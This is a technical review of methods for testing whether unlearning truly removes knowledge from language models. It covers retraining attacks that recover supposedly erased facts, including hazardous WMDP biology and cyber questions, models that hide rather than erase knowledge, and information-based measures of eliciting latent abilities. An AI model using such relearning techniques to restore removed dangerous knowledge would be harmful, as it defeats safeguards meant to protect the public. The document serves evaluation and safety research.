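$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, treated as a random variable, $\theta$ is the weights after ordinary training, $U$ is the unlearning method and $I$ is mutual information. The weights may still vary from one training run to the next, as long as the variation doesn't depend on the answer.

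The definition works only for answers that nobody could guess from the model's other knowledge. For example, unlearning the WHO's founding date can't make the weights independent of that date if the model retains the date of the first World Health Assembly.

Nobody can compute the mutual information between a large model's weights and the answer to a question, since it would take many training runs with different histories. But if a procedure can extract the answer from the weights more often than chance, the mutual information must be above zero. For a question with two equally likely answers, a procedure that is right 90% of the time shows that the weights contain at least 0.53 of the one bit needed to determine the answer. A procedure that fails sets no upper limit on the mutual information, because another procedure might succeed.

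### Splitting the facts

The test uses a set of independent facts that the model knew before unlearning. Independent here means that knowing all but one of the facts doesn't help anyone guess the remaining one. The evaluator splits the facts at random into a training set T and a test set V, and the developer applies unlearning to both. The evaluator then fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and asks it about V.

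If unlearning has only given the model a general habit of not answering such questions, fine-tuning on T should remove the habit, and the model should answer questions about V again. If unlearning has erased the facts, fine-tuning on T can't restore those in V, because T contains no information about them.

Deeb and Roger describe this as a contest. The developer looks for the unlearning method $U^*$ that leaves the least for the best attack to find:

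$$U^* = \arg\min_U \max_A \; \mathbb{E}_{(T,V)} \left[ \text{Accuracy}_V \left( A_T(U_{T \cup V}(\theta)) \right) \right]$$

Here $A_T$ is any attack that uses the weights and the facts in T, and the average is over random splits. Fine-tuning on T is one such attack, so the best attack is at least as accurate as fine-tuning.

Earlier evaluators often retrained a model on the forgotten facts and measured how quickly it relearned them. This method has no clear standard of comparison, since a model that needs fifty steps might be recovering old knowledge or just learning quickly. Evaluators also had to keep the training short to avoid teaching the model the answers. When the training facts are independent of the test facts, the evaluator can train for much longer.

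Deeb and Roger built four datasets:

| Dataset | Content | How they limited shared information |
|---|---|---|
| Years | major events of the twentieth century | random split |
| MMLU | exam questions from many subjects | regrouped the subjects into ten categories and kept each category whole |
| WMDP-Deduped | questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity | removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, leaving 785 of 3,260 |
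| Random Birthdays | invented people and their years of birth | generated names and years at random |

The models had already learned the facts in Years, MMLU and WMDP during pretraining, but Deeb and Roger had to fine-tune the models on the invented birthdays before they could apply unlearning.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference makes the target facts less probable while training the model on material it should keep. RMU disturbs the model's internal activations on the target subject. The third, random incorrect answer, trains the model on false versions of the facts. They used plain sentences for unlearning and four-option multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format. In the main comparison, they considered only unlearned models whose accuracy on retained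 material had fallen by no more than 5%.

### The recovery rate

The main result is a ratio:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

If the unlearned model gets 72% of V right after retraining and the original gets 80%, the recovery rate is 72/80, or 0.90. This slightly overstates recovery, because random guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives 47/55, or 0.85. Without the correction, complete removal would still give a recovery rate of 25/80, or 0.31.

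For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. On Years, retraining brought back most of the accuracy on V even after Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%.

On the invented birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and random incorrect answer had rates below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100% on these birthdays, rates this low are hardly better than guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a superficial way that further training can easily reverse. They tried only one dataset of this kind, but the result is a good reason not to judge an unlearning method on invented facts alone.

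The original model, whose score is the denominator, has to go through the same retraining, because training on T can raise the score of a model that hasn't unlearned anything. Suppose the original model scores 70% before retraining and 80% after, and the unlearned model scores 72% after retraining. Dividing 72% by 70% would give a recovery rate of 1.03, as if unlearning had added knowledge.

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) used unlearning methods to try to remove Llama 3's knowledge of biology, then fine-tuned the model on general web text. With a method called LLMU, accuracy on biology questions fell from 69.6% to 11.7% after unlearning, then rose to 71.3% after fine-tuning, above the original score. The original model hadn't had the extra fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much of the lost accuracy came back, though it was clearly most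 of it.

### Sampling error and the choice of the best run

Deeb and Roger tested 157 facts in each of two runs with different choices of V. Accuracy is least certain near 50%, where the 95% margin is

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{2 \times 157}} \approx 0.055$$

or about 5.5 percentage points. The margin on a recovery rate is wider, since both accuracies are uncertain. If their errors are independent, the 0.90 in the example has a margin of about 0.08 either way, and the corrected 0.85 has a margin of about 0.11. The true margins are probably smaller, because both models answer the same questions, so an unusually easy V raises both scores. A difference of a few points between two unlearning methods still means little with this many facts.

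The margin also doesn't account for how Deeb and Roger chose the scores they reported. They retrained each model at six learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, and tested it on V after each of six passes through T. They reported the score from the best pass at the best learning rate. This makes sense for testing whether any version of the attack succeeds, but taking the highest of 36 scores on V also favors scores that are high by chance.

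The bias matters little when both models score around 80%, because it raises the top and bottom of the ratio by similar amounts. It matters more near chance, where it can make a model that knows none of the facts appear to know some. An evaluator can avoid the bias by splitting the facts into three parts, one for training, one for choosing the settings and one for the final score. Roberts and colleagues did this with their 10%.

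### Checking that the facts are independent

If the training facts (T) help a model guess the test facts (V), retraining on T can raise its score on V even if all its knowledge of V was removed. Dividing by the original model's score doesn't correct for this. For example, if the original model scores 80% on V and a model with no knowledge of V could reach 40% by training on T, the recovery rate would be 0.50 even after complete removal.

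The direct check is to train a control model the same way. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the invented birthdays, trained it on T and tested it on V. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. They conclude that the birthdays share little information, which seems fair, but the six points above guessing need an explanation.

Choosing the best of 36 scores could account for most of the right answers above chance. On 157 questions, 31.2% is 49 right answers, where guessing would average 39. If a model guessed independently in all 36 combinations of learning rate and pass, its best score would average about 32%. The real scores are closely correlated, so luck would add somewhat less. The answer options may also have raised the score. If the wrong years tend to fall on both sides of the right one, for instance, a model can learn to avoid the earliest and latest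 options without knowing when anyone was born.

Whatever the cause, the control's score is a better baseline than 25%, because it includes everything the procedure supplies. If the models in the worked example had answered the birthday questions, subtracting the control's 31.2 points from both scores would give a recovery rate of 0.84.

This check covers only the birthdays, while the 88% figure comes from the other datasets. A control for major events of the twentieth century is hard to find, because any model capable enough for the test was probably trained on text about them. Some leakage is likely. One example from Years is Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975, and a model that learned from T that Franco died that year could guess the answer. But a random selection of events probably contains few such pairs, and they could hardly explain recovery on this scale.

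In an earlier version of Deeb and Roger's dataset of random birthdays, a few names appeared more than once with different years, and retraining recovered the forgotten birthdays. After a reviewer asked about the duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and random incorrect answer. It isn't obvious why the duplicates mattered, since a second, different birthday for the same name shouldn't reveal the first. A control is therefore worth running even when the facts look independent.

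Other researchers have run such controls on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, and their results seem to conflict. For *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues wrote a multiple-choice version with ten questions for each author. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, even though their answers couldn't have been in Phi-1.5's original training data. Feng and colleagues conclude that patterns in TOFU let a model learn about some authors from others.

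In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a control model trained on 190 of the authors and tested it on the full names of some of the other ten. Its score stayed at 0% throughout retraining on related questions, even when the retraining set contained some of the answers. For example, one set included the fact that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, and a test question asked for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date.

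The difference probably comes from the scoring. Yoon and colleagues' model had to write the exact full name to score a point, whereas Feng and colleagues' model only had to choose among options, where a vague hint is enough. Someone who sees the name Al-Kuwaiti, for example, will pick Kuwait as the birthplace. A set of facts may therefore be independent enough for open questions but not for multiple-choice ones, so the control must be tested in the same format as the model being studied.

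This design doesn't work for testing skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, where any set of exercises large enough to train on will teach something that helps with the rest. The design can still test whether a model knows a particular fact about coding, such as what a command does.

### When the answers come back

If the facts are independent and a control model stays near chance, high accuracy on the held-out facts (V) shows that the unlearned model still had the information. The evaluator doesn't need to know how unlearning hid it or how retraining recovered it.

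A control can support this conclusion even when the retraining set includes some of the forgotten facts. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, compared unlearned models with one that had never trained on the TOFU facts in question. Their measure, extraction strength, runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a model can reproduce more of the forgotten answers. For Llama-3.2-1B the averages were:

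| Model | Before retraining | After training on retained facts | After training on retained and forgotten facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forgotten facts | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Unlearned with gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 |
| Unlearned with RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |

The same retraining raised the control's score by less than 0.01, so it was far too brief to teach the answers from scratch. Since the RMU model's score rose by more than 0.6, that model must have kept most of what it needed to answer.

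A small training set can also rule out the possibility that fine-tuning taught the model the answers. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which a model scored 29.9% on a biology benchmark after unlearning. Training it on five examples of material it was supposed to keep raised its score to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had scored before unlearning. The benchmark has more than a thousand questions, so five examples can't contain the answers.

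But part of a recovery like this may come from repairing general damage. In one of Doshi and Stickland's unlearned models, perplexity on ordinary web text, which measures how badly a model predicts the text, rose from 7.9 to about two billion. Such a model can hardly process a question, and some fine-tuning on normal text will improve its answers on every subject. The biology must still have been in the weights, because retraining returned the score to 64.7%, almost exactly the original 64.6%. But the score of 7.4% before retraining was not good evidence of forgetting. It was far below chance because the model often failed to answer at all, and when it did answer, it was right 47% of the time.

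The design also works on a model that hasn't undergone unlearning. The evaluator trains it on T, tests it on V and compares its score with that of a control model given the same training. She can't calculate a recovery rate because there is no original model's score to divide by, but she can estimate how much the model knows. This is the same as closed-book question answering, except that the training and test sets don't overlap and there is a control model.

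### When the answers don't come back

If retraining fails, the information may be gone, or the attack may have been too weak. To find out how easily their method could miss hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained the facts.

They taught Llama 3 the invented birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, so the facts had to go into the first half. Then they froze the first half and ran unlearning on the second, so unlearning could block the birthdays from reaching the output but couldn't erase them. To keep unlearning from blocking all birthdays, they required the model to keep answering questions about other invented people. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays it was supposed to forget and stayed at 82% on the others. After retraining on T, accuracy on V rose to 83%.

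So retraining can undo hiding even when the model has to treat similar people differently. It might not work on a model that hid each fact by a separate mechanism, for example in a different layer, because retraining on T could then restore the facts in T and leave V hidden. Deeb and Roger expect that their method could fail in this case and say that it doesn't guarantee removal. The stress test doesn't settle the question, since one mechanism in the second half of the layers could have been hiding all the target birthdays.

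The low recovery rates on the Random Birthdays dataset are ambiguous for the same reason. Gradient difference may have erased the birthdays, or it may have hidden them in a way that training on other birthdays doesn't reverse. The stress test also used gradient difference on birthdays, and the facts were recovered, but only because the fixed layers had protected them from unlearning.

Trying more training settings can change the result. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model whose developers had used RepNoise, a technique designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. They had to try more settings than for the other models, but eventually reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model. An evaluator who stopped early would have reported that the knowledge was gone.

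Whether a model appears to recover information also depends on the scoring rule. Feng and colleagues retrained unlearned models and scored the same questions in two ways. The models mostly returned to the original accuracy when scored by the probabilities of the letters A to D, but some models, particularly those unlearned with a method called NPO, didn't when scored by the probabilities of the full answers. A model that fails to recover under one rule may therefore still contain the information, and recovery under either rule is enough to show that it does, provided that a control model doesn't improve under the same rule.

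*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that retraining a model on some unlearned facts recovered few of the others. It unlearned facts on five topics, retrained the model on two of them and tested it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after the shortest training and 9 of 60 after the longest. Within a single topic, training on two questions recovered none of the other 18. Successful removal would produce results like these, but the samples are small, and 0 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. The five topics may also differ enough that training on two does little to expose facts that are still hidden in the others. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested other unlearning methods on a different dataset. In the worst case, training on a tenth of the forgotten facts raised accuracy on the rest from zero to above 60%.

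Low recovery can also mean that unlearning damaged the model. Chen and colleagues propose a method that deletes weights used mostly for the target facts. Its strongest version had an extraction strength of 0.079 after training on retained facts, close to the control's 0.063. But its score for general usefulness was 0.464, compared with 0.597 for the control, so a general loss of ability may explain some of its poor performance on the forgotten facts. An evaluator should therefore report accuracy on retained facts before and after retraining.

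Similar drops in accuracy can come from very different changes inside a model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 unlearning methods by how much they changed the sensitivity of a model's predictions to its weights. Some methods changed almost nothing, some mainly affected the target subject, and others affected neighbouring subjects at least as much. As Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge, these measurements don't show whether a fact has gone, but they can show whether a failed attempt to recover it comes with widespread damage.

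### Unrelated text and similar wording

The choice of T also affects whether hidden answers return. In some experiments, almost any text has been enough. Doshi and Stickland used OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages, and recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on biology and cybersecurity in both models they tested. The largest shortfall was on biology, where one model originally scored 64.6% and recovered to 59.9%. The web pages weren't multiple-choice questions and weren't chosen for their subject, so the unlearned models must have been easy to restore.

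Other researchers had reported that text on the same subject as the forgotten facts works best. Yoon and colleagues argue that this was partly an artefact of unequal training. In an earlier benchmark called BLUR, each model made one pass through its set of text, and the related sets were often larger than the unrelated ones, so models trained on related text often got more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps and recorded its best result during training, most of the advantage disappeared. For facts about Harry Potter, *Lorem ipsum*, the meaningless Latin that printers use as filler, worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

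They then tested whether the form of the retraining questions matters more than their subject. The model was made to forget facts about ten TOFU authors, then tested on some of those authors' full names. One retraining set had other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born or what they wrote. Another had questions about different authors' full names, in almost the same words as the test questions. Retraining on the similarly worded questions consistently recovered more of the forgotten names. In one comparison, it recovered names after a few training steps, while retraining on questions about the same authors recovered none.

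Yoon and colleagues explain this by looking at what unlearning had suppressed. An answer such as "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" consists of a stock phrase and a name. Unlearning made the stock phrase much less probable and had a smaller effect on the name. Training on similar sentences restored the phrase, and the model then produced the name. This fits the idea that the model had acquired a habit of not answering, one that mainly affected the stock phrase.

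An evaluator who trains on facts worded differently from the test may miss knowledge that she would have found with matching wording. Splitting the facts at random usually avoids this problem, because both sets come from the same collection. The risk is greater when she splits by topic to keep the facts independent, as in *Unlearning That Lasts*, because different topics often lead to different kinds of question. She can rewrite both sets in a common format and then run the control again, since the new wording could introduce patterns.

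Retraining on similarly worded questions may not undo every unlearning method. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the target questions in many ways before unlearning, the names were suppressed about as strongly as the stock phrases. After enough unlearning, the retraining no longer brought any names back. They regard this as more robust forgetting, and it could be. But the paraphrases also removed the shared sentence pattern that had made the retraining work, so the names may still be in the weights and recoverable by a different attack.

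## Counting the information that fine-tuning supplies

Evaluators can test a model's knowledge of dates and birthplaces by fine-tuning it on some facts and testing it on others. This doesn't work for abilities such as arithmetic or coding, because practice on some problems helps with the others. If a model solves new multiplication problems after training on old ones, the training may have brought out an ability the model already had (elicitation) or given it a new one (teaching). An evaluator can try to tell which by measuring how much information the training had to supply. If the model needed very little to go from failing to succeeding, it probably had most of the ability already.

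*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why the difference between bringing out an ability and teaching it matters for safety. Someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a dangerous ability that is already in the weights, while teaching the ability takes more of both. But a model that has the ability and a model that lacks it may get the same zero-shot score.

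### Training only a few numbers

The simplest way to limit what training can supply is to let it change very few numbers. Radiya-Dixit (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, found that fine-tuning moves BERT's weights only slightly, and that training the most critical layers is enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) goes much further, with experiments that train a random selection of a model's parameters and leave the rest alone. The result is the share of the possible improvement that this recovers:

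$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{s_k - s_0}{s_{\text{full}} - s_0}$$

Here $s_0$ is the score before training, $s_k$ the score after training $k$ parameters and $s_{\text{full}}$ the score after full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If a model scored 30% before training and 70% after full fine-tuning, recovering 50% of the gap would mean a score of 50%, and recovering 95% would mean a score of 68%. The relationship followed an S-shaped curve across several task types and model families. The parameter counts are upper bounds on the minimum needed, since a better choice of parameters might need fewer.

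In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, after reinforcement learning that trained only 13 numbers. That was within 5% of full fine-tuning. Each number takes up 16 bits, so the training can't have written more than 208 bits into the model.

The number of trained parameters therefore sets a ceiling on the information supplied, but it doesn't measure that information. A trained parameter may hold far less than its 16 bits, and its effect depends on how it connects to the rest of the model. The 13-parameter experiment used a method called TinyLoRA. In the notation of *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), its change to a matrix of weights is

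$$\Delta W = U \Sigma \left( \sum_i v_i P_i \right) V^T$$

Training sets only the numbers $v_i$. The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the model's existing weights, and each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix. Changing one $v_i therefore shifts a whole matrix of weights in a direction that depends on what the model learned earlier. If the model already contains useful directions, training only thirteen numbers can have a large effect.

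The number of parameters needed also depends on the task and the kind of training. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026), an image classifier needed more trained parameters to learn CIFAR-100 than CIFAR-10, though the network was almost the same size. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* reports that supervised fine-tuning must put many more bits into a model than reinforcement learning to perform well, presumably because supervised training also rewards the model for copying the wording of the solutions. The same ability could therefore look elicited after reinforcement learning but taught after supervised fine-tuning.

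The parameter count greatly overstates the information that full fine-tuning supplies. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier work that compressed the changes from fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter. For the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, that would still be about 3 billion bits. The paper's whole GSM8K training set takes up only about 30 million bits, and training can't have taken more information from the data than the data contained.

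Answer format may also account for part of the recovered gap. A base model might work out that the answer is 18, then go on to write another question, and the marking program would score it as wrong. Training a few dozen parameters might be enough to make it stop. The three pretrained models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Programs that short mostly consisted of a compressed prompt. Since 545 bytes is too little to teach a model arithmetic, the program must mainly have changed how Olmo3 responded, perhaps partly by making it work step by step.

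An evaluator testing arithmetic should therefore measure the gap from a baseline score at which the model already answers in the right format. A prompt with demonstrations of an unrelated task in the same format could provide that baseline. Otherwise, "50% of the gap" may mean only that the model has learned to put its answer where the marking program reads it.

### The cost of sending an answer

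Donoway and colleagues measure the information more directly, using excess description length (EDL). EDL starts from the ordinary training loss, which is also the length of a code. If a model gives the right answer a probability $p$, a code based on the model's predictions can transmit that answer in $-\log_2 p$ bits. An answer with a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits, one with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 takes 0 bits.

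Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers (the labels). She could fine-tune her copy and send Bob the new weights, which would take billions of bits. She could instead send him the answers one at a time, as in Voita and Titov's method for probes, and let him repeat the training. Here the whole model, not just a probe, learns from each answer before Alice encodes the next one.

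The total cost of sending $n$ answers is

$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ its answer and $p_{i-1}$ the model after training on the first $i-1$ examples. MDL stands for minimum description length. Each answer has to be encoded before the model trains on it, since otherwise the model could memorise the answer and the cost would fall to almost nothing.

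Not all of this cost represents something the model learned. Some answers remain hard to predict even after training, and Alice would have to pay for that uncertainty with any set of questions. Donoway and colleagues therefore finish the training, which may involve many more passes through the same examples, and measure the final model's average loss on new questions, $L_{\text{test}}$. The final model would need about $n L_{\text{test}}$ bits to encode $n$ new answers. The difference is

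$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n L_{\text{test}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \ell_i - L_{\text{test}} \right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ the first time the model sees it. EDL is an estimate of how much of the information in the answers went into the weights in a form that helps with new questions. An evaluator can calculate it from an ordinary training log and a held-out test.

An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any setting of the weights could achieve. That figure is usually unknown for a language model, so Donoway and colleagues subtract the loss the model reached instead.

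### Two models and four examples

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes two models on the same four questions, with these results in bits:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass losses | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 |
| Sum (MDL) | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Final test loss | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Four times the test loss | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| EDL | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Both models start with a loss of 2 bits, the same as a blind guess among four options. After fine-tuning, A typically gives the right answer a probability of about 76%, and B about 35%. B has the lower EDL only because it learned less. If the evaluator treated a low EDL as a sign of elicitation, she would conclude that B already had the ability, although B still mostly lacks it.

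She has to compare the total with the improvement it produced. A's loss fell by 1.6 bits per question, from 2.0 to 0.4, while B's fell by 0.5. Dividing EDL by the improvement gives 1.5 for A and 2.8 for B. This ratio would be 1 if all of a model's learning came from the first example, and it rises as the learning is spread over more examples. By that measure, A looks more like a model that already had the ability.

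Even this comparison depends on where the training stopped. B's loss was still falling at the fourth example, and with forty examples it might fall to A's level or stay at 1.5 bits. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the training with larger and larger sets, starting from the original model each time, then plot EDL per example against set size and report the test score at each size.

### How EDL behaves in simple cases

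Donoway and colleagues use several simplified examples to show what makes the total rise and fall. They warn that real learning mixes these effects.

If the answers are random, there is no pattern to learn. With four equally likely answers, each one takes 2 bits to encode on the first pass. The model may memorise the training answers, but new ones still take 2 bits, so EDL is zero. EDL can be negative if the model becomes overconfident and its test loss rises.

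Independent facts behave like random answers for a model that has never learned them. If invented people's birth years are spread evenly over a century, each year takes about 6.6 bits to encode, and training on some people doesn't reduce that number for the others. If the model has stored the years but isn't expressing them, a few examples may lower the loss sharply, and EDL will be positive. For independent facts, a positive EDL beyond what format explains is therefore evidence of elicitation. Telling a large amount of learning from a small one becomes a problem for skills, where training on some examples does help with others.

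A single example can matter a great deal if it settles which rule to follow. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One demonstration shows which kind of answer the evaluator wants, and the model can then use arithmetic it already knows on every later question. If eight rules are equally likely and each predicts a different answer, seeing one answer supplies the 3 bits needed to identify the rule. The model may then answer thousands of questions correctly using those 3 bits and what it already knew.

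The mutual information between a label and the rule can't exceed the label's entropy, so a yes-or-no label supplies at most 1 bit about the rule on average. Donoway and colleagues also claim that such a label can carry many bits despite its low entropy, but this can be true only of a single surprising label. If only one of the eight rules predicts "yes", a "yes" supplies 3 bits but comes up one time in eight. A "no" supplies about 0.2 bits, so the average is 0.54 bits.

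Teaching looks different when an ability has many parts. Suppose a task involves $K$ concepts, each example is about one of them at random, and seeing a concept once reduces the loss on later questions about it by $\Delta$ bits. Then, approximately,

$$\frac{\text{EDL}}{n} = \Delta \cdot \frac{1 - e^{-u} - u e^{-u}}{u}$$

where $u = n/K$ is the average number of examples per concept.

With 100 concepts and a saving of 1 bit each, EDL per example is about 0.05 bits after 10 examples, 0.30 after 179 and 0.10 after 1,000. It starts low because a model that has seen ten concepts still fails on most of the test. It peaks when the model has seen about 83 of the 100 concepts, then falls because new examples mostly repeat what the model has already learned. If there is only one concept, the model learns it from the first example and EDL per example falls from the start.

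A rule that rarely applies adds little to EDL. If training saves 1 bit on a tenth of the questions and nothing on the rest, the average saving is only 0.1 bits per question. In safety testing, a model might gain a dangerous ability that affects 2% of a broad test, which would barely change the EDL for the whole test. The evaluator should therefore calculate EDL separately for the questions she is worried about.

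Learning a format can also make a skill that fine-tuning has to teach look like one the model already had. Suppose a model needs two examples to learn to write "The answer is" before its answer, and this accounts for 6 bits of EDL. That comes to 0.6 bits per example in a set of 10 and 0.06 in a set of 100. If the model hasn't started to learn the skill, EDL per example falls as the set grows, just as it would if the model already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting the loss only on the words that give the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

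### The two signatures and the evidence for them

From these cases, Donoway and colleagues derive signs that should distinguish elicitation from teaching.

| | Elicitation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| EDL per example as the training set grows | falls throughout | may rise before it falls |
| Total EDL compared with the improvement | small | large |
| EDL per trained parameter at which small adapters start to fail | about 0.01–0.1 bits | more than 1 bit |

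An adapter is a small set of trainable numbers added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. If training has to supply more information than the adapter can take in, the model does worse than it would after full fine-tuning. The threshold for teaching is plausible because Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimate in *Physics of Language Models* that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The threshold for elicitation is harder to explain, and Donoway and colleagues leave it open. At that threshold of 0.01–0.1 bits per parameter, an ability that took 100 bits to elicit would need an adapter with 1,000 to 10,000 parameters, so counting parameters would greatly overstate the information that training supplied.

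*Bits That Count*, a companion paper from 2026, describes the experiments, which cover arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example recovered a large part of a model's best performance, while teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. According to Donoway and colleagues' summary, the models included Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and the falling and rising curves appeared consistently. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero.

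The best evidence comes from changing what a model knows before measuring EDL. The researchers took a task that a model had to be taught and first trained the model on a skill the task requires, in one case multiplication written with operator symbols. The task then behaved like elicitation. The curve fell where it had previously risen, and the information thresholds dropped by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Since the task was the same before and after, its difficulty can't explain the change. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of an easy task with a hard one, where a low EDL might just mean the task was easy.

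But training a model on multiplication also teaches it to answer in numbers, and that part of the saving would come from learning the format. To test this, an evaluator could give another copy of the model the same amount of training on problems with the same layout but wrong answers. If that copy then needed almost as little information as the copy trained on real multiplication, the early training would mostly have taught the format.

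### What can distort the count

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as the model. Suppose the evaluator trains model A again with a much lower learning rate. Its losses on the first pass are 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7, but after many more passes it still reaches a test loss of 0.4. Its EDL is now 7.4 − 1.6, or 5.8 bits, up from 2.4. The model, the examples and the final performance are the same, so the model can't have contained less of the ability before training. Donoway and colleagues accept this dependence and say that comparisons should hold the procedure fixed. Fixing the procedure helps in comparing models, but the same learning rate may suit one model better than another, so it would be safer to try several rates on each.

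The order of the examples adds noise. Alice's total will be higher if the hardest questions come first, when the model can predict least. Donoway and colleagues suggest reporting how much the total varies across different orders and datasets, especially for small sets. A total from a single run of four examples, like the ones above, would be of little use.

There is also no clear boundary between the two regimes. In the model with $K$ concepts, the same formula describes both, and only the number of things left to learn differs. A model that already knows 80 of 100 concepts needs some elicitation and some teaching. If a task has 100 concepts and the evaluator's smallest training set has 500 examples, she will miss the peak, see only the falling part of the curve, and may mistake teaching for elicitation. She can avoid this by starting with one or two examples and increasing the number gradually.

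EDL counts any pattern that improves predictions on the test. If a model learns that products with "Chevrolet" in their names come from Chevrolet, EDL counts the improvement just as it would count one from real knowledge of manufacturers. Donoway and colleagues say that EDL doesn't measure understanding or show how an improvement came about. Shuffling the labels doesn't separate misleading patterns from real knowledge, because it destroys both. EDL also applies only to supervised fine-tuning so far, so it can't yet measure how much information the reinforcement learning supplied in the 13-parameter experiment.

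### The shortest program that reaches a score

The signatures and thresholds come from the researchers who proposed EDL. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, a separate group, use a different measure in bits. They ask for the length of the shortest program that, given access to a model's weights $\theta$, reaches a chosen score $\delta$ on a task $T$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

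Fixing the score in advance avoids the problem with model B, whose total was low because it had learned little. The measure also puts prompting and fine-tuning on one scale, which EDL can't do. A program can contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples with instructions for training on them, or the weights of an adapter. Its length includes its own code and whichever of these it uses, but not the model or standard software libraries.

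Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built many programs for three open models and kept the shortest they found for each score. Prompts worked best for very short programs, training examples for medium ones, and adapters for the longest. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. On mathematics, a program of about 151 kilobytes raised Olmo3-32B's score to 78.4%, only six points higher than with the 545-byte program.

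They also ran the methods on models with random weights, which shows how much the programs can supply by themselves. On GSM8K, the best score for a random version of Olmo3-7B was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version, so the pretrained weights supplied nearly everything. After the developers' further training, including instruction tuning, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that this training included the training data for GSM8K, which may explain part of the effect.

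A short working program is strong evidence that a model needed little help, but a long one is weak evidence that it needed a lot, because a shorter program may exist. For pretrained SmolLM3, the GSM8K score kept improving until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself, so that program presumably contained a complete fine-tuned copy. A program that stored the training data and repeated the training could be far shorter, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues present all their lengths as upper bounds. They decline to say how short a program must be for an adaptation to count as superficial, because they see no principled place to draw the line.

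### How quickly a model learns something again

Researchers were using training speed as a sign of stored knowledge well before they counted bits. If someone has forgotten a language but relearns it faster than a beginner, some of it must have survived. Psychologists call the time saved "savings". *Lost but not erased* (2026) applies the idea to speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another. The researchers retrained the models on the first language, tested them every 100 steps and estimated how many steps they needed to reach a chosen accuracy. As a beginner's baseline, they used models without that history. They acknowledge that the accuracy threshold was arbitrary.

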